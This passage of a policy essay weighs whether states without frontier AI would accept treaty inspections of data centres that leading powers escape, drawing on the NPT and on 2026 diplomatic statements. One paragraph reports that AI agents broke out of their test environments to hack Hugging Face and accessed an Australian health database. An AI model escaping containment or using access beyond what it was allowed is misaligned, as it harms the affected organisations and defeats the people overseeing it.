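The chips in Belmar belong to a company from Arden, but the draft treaty makes each party responsible for the chip clusters in its own territory. Belmar would have to register them, update the register every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before anyone moved them, and admit inspectors. Belmar's government might know little about what the chips were computing, since the software and records belong to the company.

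The company could also change Belmar's obligations without asking Belmar's government. If it ran its next large training project in Belmar instead of Arden, Belmar would come under both training rules for a model it would not own. Nuclear inspection also falls on the host country, which is why Urenco's Dutch and American plants face different rules. But a company can move a training project to another country over a network connection, which it cannot do with a uranium plant.

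The United Arab Emirates, for example, could have to answer to inspectors for work done at its Abu Dhabi campus for customers in other countries.

The duty could instead fall on the company's home state. Belfield describes American reporting requirements of the time that covered large computing jobs in foreign data centres owned by American companies. But a home state cannot let inspectors into a building in another country, so a shared duty seems best. Arden would make its company hand over the records, and Belmar would let inspectors into the building. The draft treaty already takes this approach to banned research. If a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, all three states have to stop the work. The treaty's training limits also bind any entity within a party's jurisdiction, which could include Arden's company wherever it trains. Belmar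 would still have to register the chips and give access to the building.

### A frontier without a date

The NPT's class of nuclear-weapon states has been closed since 1967, but the class of "frontier" AI systems keeps changing because it covers whatever is close to the most capable at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4, a frontier model when it came out in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a fifth of the 10²⁶ that governments soon used to define the frontier. In 2024, Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030.

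A status rule for AI would therefore need either a fixed date or a list that changed. With a fixed date, Arden would stay exempt and Corvia would stay under inspection, even if Arden's industry collapsed or Corvia took the lead. With a changing list, a state could escape inspection by training a more powerful model, which would reward the race that most of these agreements are meant to slow. Inspecting only the frontier powers would avoid that reward but would give states a reason to hide their best work or stay just below the threshold.

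The list could also change quickly. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

States can also use advanced AI without training any. Companies release some models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. If the best of these trailed the best closed models by a few months, Corvia could download it and have roughly what Arden's companies had been selling a few months earlier. Neither training rule would apply, because the training took place elsewhere.

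Inspectors could do little about the use of AI models that are already public. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop it, so their draft agreement only limits how much further training anyone can give these models.

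## Would states without frontier AI accept inspections that frontier powers escape?

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Almost all the speakers came from countries without frontier AI. Their best-reported statements were about who should write the rules and who should get the benefits, and did not mention inspection.

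### What these governments have asked for

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi compared AI to nuclear power as a technology that can destroy or do good, according to Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way*. The summit's declaration was supported by 87 countries, including the United States, China, Iran and Israel. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and contains nothing about inspection or verification, which probably helps explain why so many countries supported it.

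IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports that in September India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended every country's right to develop its own models. CFR's *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order* traces this position to a worry that others are using new technologies to preserve the current order and deny rising powers room to grow.

The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, made a joint statement with China at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for financing, training, technology transfer and respect for national sovereignty. It cited the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which had found that computing power, models and expertise are highly concentrated. The statement did not ask for inspections of frontier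 AI, perhaps partly because China joined it.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva meeting. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the recurring themes included AI divides, infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children.

Brazil endorsed the New Delhi declaration and belongs to the Group of 77 and BRICS, a club of large emerging economies. In their September declaration, BRICS leaders asked for access, safety and cooperation but offered no restraint on frontier development, an omission Mithun MK (2026) criticized in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*.

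African governments want different things from AI rules. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes South Africa's foreign minister asking for an African stake in the rules and linking this to the continent's minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo's prime minister made a similar link to cobalt. Nigeria's vice president was more worried about overregulation: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

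Saudi Arabia told the Assembly about its plans for an international network of AI training centres. Saudi and Emirati companies have accepted American security and reporting conditions in return for chips. Those deals are the most relevant evidence of how Gulf states would behave, but a company's export licence is much narrower than a treaty.

Pakistan has come closest to addressing unequal restraint. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work catches up, and that the heads of several rival companies backed the idea. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, replied at the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He warned that safety could turn into "technological exclusion" if a few countries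 set the pace while restrictions held others back, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

None of these governments has said whether it would admit AI inspectors, or whether it would still do so if the United States and China did not. Finland and Norway's September appeal went furthest, asking for independent evaluation of frontier models, but it did not specify who else would have to open their data centres. The arguments for expecting acceptance or refusal are therefore inferred from what governments want from AI and how they have treated other inspection rules.

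### The case that they would accept

Most countries would have very little to show an inspector. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 count that found AI chips in the public cloud data centres of only 30 countries. Companies and universities elsewhere have some chips, but a typical developing country would be in much the same position as a state with a small quantities protocol, and signing would place almost no burden on it.

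Countries that want large data centres depend on imported chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft superintelligence treaty, expects this dependence to lead most countries with many chips to join, since they also rely on trade with the United States, China or both. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the experience of India and the UAE that complete independence in AI is unrealistic for most countries, though they need not depend on Washington or Beijing.

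In return, the treaty's backers would also let members use the coalition's monitored computing clusters for beneficial purposes and give poorer members technical help. The MIRI team recognises that smaller countries may hesitate over the cost of monitoring, so it wants the founding members to do most of that work in the early years. These offers match the Group of 77's requests for infrastructure, financing and expertise fairly well.

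The best argument for joining is that AI accidents can cross borders. In July 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia could not have prevented this by regulating Australian companies. *India's AI Gambit*, from the Indian think tank NatStrat, argues that India has its own interest in global rules because terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons.

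This argument supports inspecting the companies that build such agents. It gives Australia a reason to want inspectors in California, but much less reason to admit them in Sydney while companies in California remain closed to inspectors.

### The case that they would refuse

Among important states, India is the most likely to refuse. It rejected the NPT as discriminatory, and in October 2026 it was still calling for universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable nuclear disarmament, according to Times of Oman's *India calls for legally binding framework for nuclear disarmament at UN* (2026). The same month, it supported "non-discriminatory" implementation of the chemical and biological weapons conventions, according to The New Indian Express' *India urges global vigilance over transfer of sensitive weapons technology* (2026). An AI treaty that exempted the two leading powers would repeat the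 feature of the NPT that India has objected to since 1968.

Brazil and Egypt would have similar objections, though their past refusals also protected other interests. Their experience with the Additional Protocol would make them cautious about any agreement that let inspectors' powers grow later.

AI is also worth more to most governments than nuclear weapons were. Most NPT members gave up weapons they did not want or could not build, and kept the right to nuclear power. AI inspections would cover a technology they hope to use in hospitals, schools, farms and offices. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said India is more immediately concerned with wider adoption than with slowing a frontier it has not reached. A government with that priority may see inspectors mainly as a source of delay.

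Espionage would be a bigger worry at a data centre than at a nuclear plant, because a single data centre can hold tax records, medical files, company secrets and military software. Even its location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The draft superintelligence treaty would make this worse by passing everything its technical body learned to the American and Chinese governments. After UNSCOM, other states would have good reason to assume that intelligence services would use that information.

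In the NPT, the five nuclear-weapon states at least promised to negotiate on disarmament, whereas the leading AI powers have made no comparable binding commitment. At the Security Council in September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." The United States and China have reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, but it does not open either country's data centres to anyone else.

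Refusing would probably also be easier than the treaty's backers expect, because some states have leverage. Malaysia and other hosts offer land, water and electricity that AI companies need. NatStrat points out that India supplies many of those companies' customers and much of their talent and data. States that refuse could also partner with China. Pakistan is a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that Beijing is setting up, and Xi Jinping proposed cooperation on open-source AI at the BRICS summit.

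States can also download open-weight models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, whose author advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, describes this as one of the main ways for poorer countries to build their own AI capacity. It argues that restricting access without offering a good alternative pushes people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored computers. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

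Most countries would probably sign even an unequal agreement, since it would require little of them. The refusals would come from a few countries with large AI ambitions, such as India, where inspection would be more useful than in other countries without frontier AI. States hosting foreign data centres, such as the UAE, would probably comply for as long as they needed further chip shipments.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

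The NPT could exempt five states from inspection and still achieve much of its purpose, because one of its main aims was to limit how many countries had nuclear weapons. Each new nuclear state brings its own leaders, rivals and chances of an accident. Inspections in Japan and Germany could help keep those countries from building weapons, even if no one inspected American plants.

AI danger is distributed differently. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites figures from Epoch AI suggesting that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%, which leaves 10% for everyone else. Suppose that danger is proportional to computing power and that inspection halves it wherever inspectors go:

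inspect everyone except the two leaders: 10% × ½ = 5% less danger

inspect only the two leaders: 90% × ½ = 45% less danger

These numbers are only illustrative. Danger from new and poorly understood abilities is probably even more concentrated than the chips, because it comes from a handful of the largest training runs. Danger from criminals using existing models is more spread out. A newcomer might also be more careless than an established company, so it could pose a large risk even with little computing power.

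The exemption makes more sense if governments think that the leading companies are already adequately controlled at home and that the main risk is the spread of dangerous AI. But the accidents of 2026 involved agents from a leading American company. The MIRI team itself argues that a single careless project anywhere could be catastrophic, which is a reason to inspect every country capable of such a project.

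NPT inspections also made non-nuclear-weapon states safer from one another, as inspectors in Argentina did for Brazil. An unequal AI agreement could not give states without frontier AI the same benefit. Inspecting a data centre in Kenya would do much less for Tanzania if neither country is near the frontier. Both would accept foreign inspectors but learn almost nothing about the American and Chinese systems that worry them.

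Refusing inspection also has different effects for AI than for nuclear weapons. India could build weapons to deter its enemies because it stayed out of the NPT. A country that rejects AI inspection and trains its own model may become less dependent on foreign companies, but its model will not protect it from an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory. That risk makes a universal agreement more valuable to everyone, but it doesn't make an unequal one more attractive, because an agreement that exempts those laboratories would not prevent the accident either.

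### What would make inspection easier to accept

Proposals to make AI inspection fairer answer different complaints, and some are much cheaper than others.

| Remedy | Objection it meets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the frontier powers first | Nothing binds the strong | Washington and Beijing must open their most valuable sites |
| One threshold with no exemptions | The rule repeats the NPT's two classes | Governments lose the right to shield military projects completely |
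| Regional mutual inspection | Inspectors may spy for a great power | Scarce experts check sites that pose little danger |
| A right to contest findings | Accusations may be biased or wrong | Delay |
| A shared inspectorate | Other states have no role in inspection | More people could learn dangerous secrets |
| Access to AI in exchange | Inspection holds back development | Chips, electricity and training |

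Inspecting the frontier powers first would do the most for both safety and fairness, and it would be manageable because so few companies are at the frontier. Mithun MK proposes that frontier companies give independent evaluators access to their training systems, as part of a temporary pause that does not preserve the American and Chinese lead.

The history of the NPT suggests that a promise to be inspected first is not enough. The industrial states that joined after the United States and Britain offered to accept inspections had little leverage when few inspections followed. An AI treaty could avoid this by delaying other states' obligations until inspectors had completed a set number of visits in the United States and China. The two powers could then hold up the whole system by refusing those visits. But if they have 90% of the relevant computing power, a system without them would achieve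 little anyway.

Applying one threshold to every state would remove the formal discrimination, but a national security clause like the one in the American voluntary offer on nuclear safeguards could bring exemptions back. The same companies may build advanced AI for civilians and armed forces, so such a clause could exempt much frontier AI from inspection. Managed access, which limits what inspectors can see on site, would be a safer way to protect secrets.

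The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a light form of this rule. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the computers would check the notice before granting access. Smaller users would have no obligations at first, so most developing countries would have no new duties.

ABACC, the agency through which Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear facilities, is an attractive model for countries that don't want great powers inside their data centres. But it worked partly because the two countries had reason to watch each other, and few neighbours have that reason in AI. Regional inspectors might still help find smuggled chips, for example if Malaysia and Singapore checked each other's data centres.

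A right to contest findings would take few resources to provide and would reassure states that fear a politically motivated accusation. An appeal shouldn't suspend an inspection, because a training run may last only weeks or months and could finish before the appeal is decided. The body that hears appeals would also need to include states other than the accuser and its allies. Even a perfect appeals process would not resolve a government's complaint that its rivals face no inspection at all.

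A shared inspectorate, with inspectors hired from many countries and trained for the work, would reduce dependence on American and Chinese intelligence and provide some of the expertise that the Group of 77 has asked for. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one technique in which the inspectors and the developer agree on a test program, run it on a confidential model and learn only the result. The board doubts that this protection would withstand every attack by a government, so it also suggests neutral data centres like those in the Oxford Martin scheme.

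Giving states access to chips in exchange for accepting inspections need not be very expensive by the standards of the AI industry. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, giving 100 countries 1,000 chips each would cost about $3.1 billion, not counting buildings and electricity. Those 100,000 chips are a fifth of what the UAE reportedly planned to import each year.

But access to someone else's monitored computers would meet only part of the demand. The Group of 77 says the next divide will be over the capacity to develop and govern the technology as well as to use it. Malaysia's foreign minister wants developing countries to be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets." A country that relies on a foreign cluster could also lose access over an unrelated dispute. Inspected chips on its own territory would be a better offer, but they would be harder to monitor, and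 the country might keep them if it later left the treaty.

India seems unlikely to accept inspections in return for any combination of these benefits while the United States and China remain exempt. Small states might accept inspections for the benefits alone. Equal inspection would make India more likely to agree, as it did when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on equal terms, but India had much less use for chemical weapons than it has for AI.

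### Does wider participation weaken inspection?

Mangipudi's comparison of small and large arms control agreements suggests that giving more states a say could make inspections less effective. Large groups also decide slowly, and AI thresholds may need to change within months. If every member could block a decision, one country could protect its own secret project or hold up the system over an unrelated dispute, as has happened at NPT review conferences.

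Wider participation also creates a security problem. An inspector who understands how a frontier company trains its models could take that knowledge home. The United States would be reluctant to admit inspectors from a country it thought would pass the information to China.

Yet leaving states out of an agreement makes evasion easier. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can avoid location-based checks by renting computers in another jurisdiction. The MIRI team adds that researchers can move abroad and that members could hide forbidden projects in countries outside the agreement. Strong inspection in two countries could therefore miss a project that either had moved to a third.

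Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a few members cannot block a challenge inspection, so a large treaty can keep strong inspection powers, at least on paper. An AI treaty could use a similar rule and let a small technical body change thresholds temporarily. All members would choose that body and could later reverse its decisions. States would then share control over the rules without each needing its own people inside every data centre.

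A two-level system may work better than either a small agreement or a universal one. The United States and China would inspect each other closely, since each has the motive and the expertise, while other members would report large training runs and accept lighter checks. The two powers might decide to overlook each other's violations, so an international inspectorate would need to verify some of their findings with its own measurements, much as the IAEA does with ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency run by Brazil and Argentina. The inspectorate could include specialists from countries without frontier AI whom both governments had cleared.
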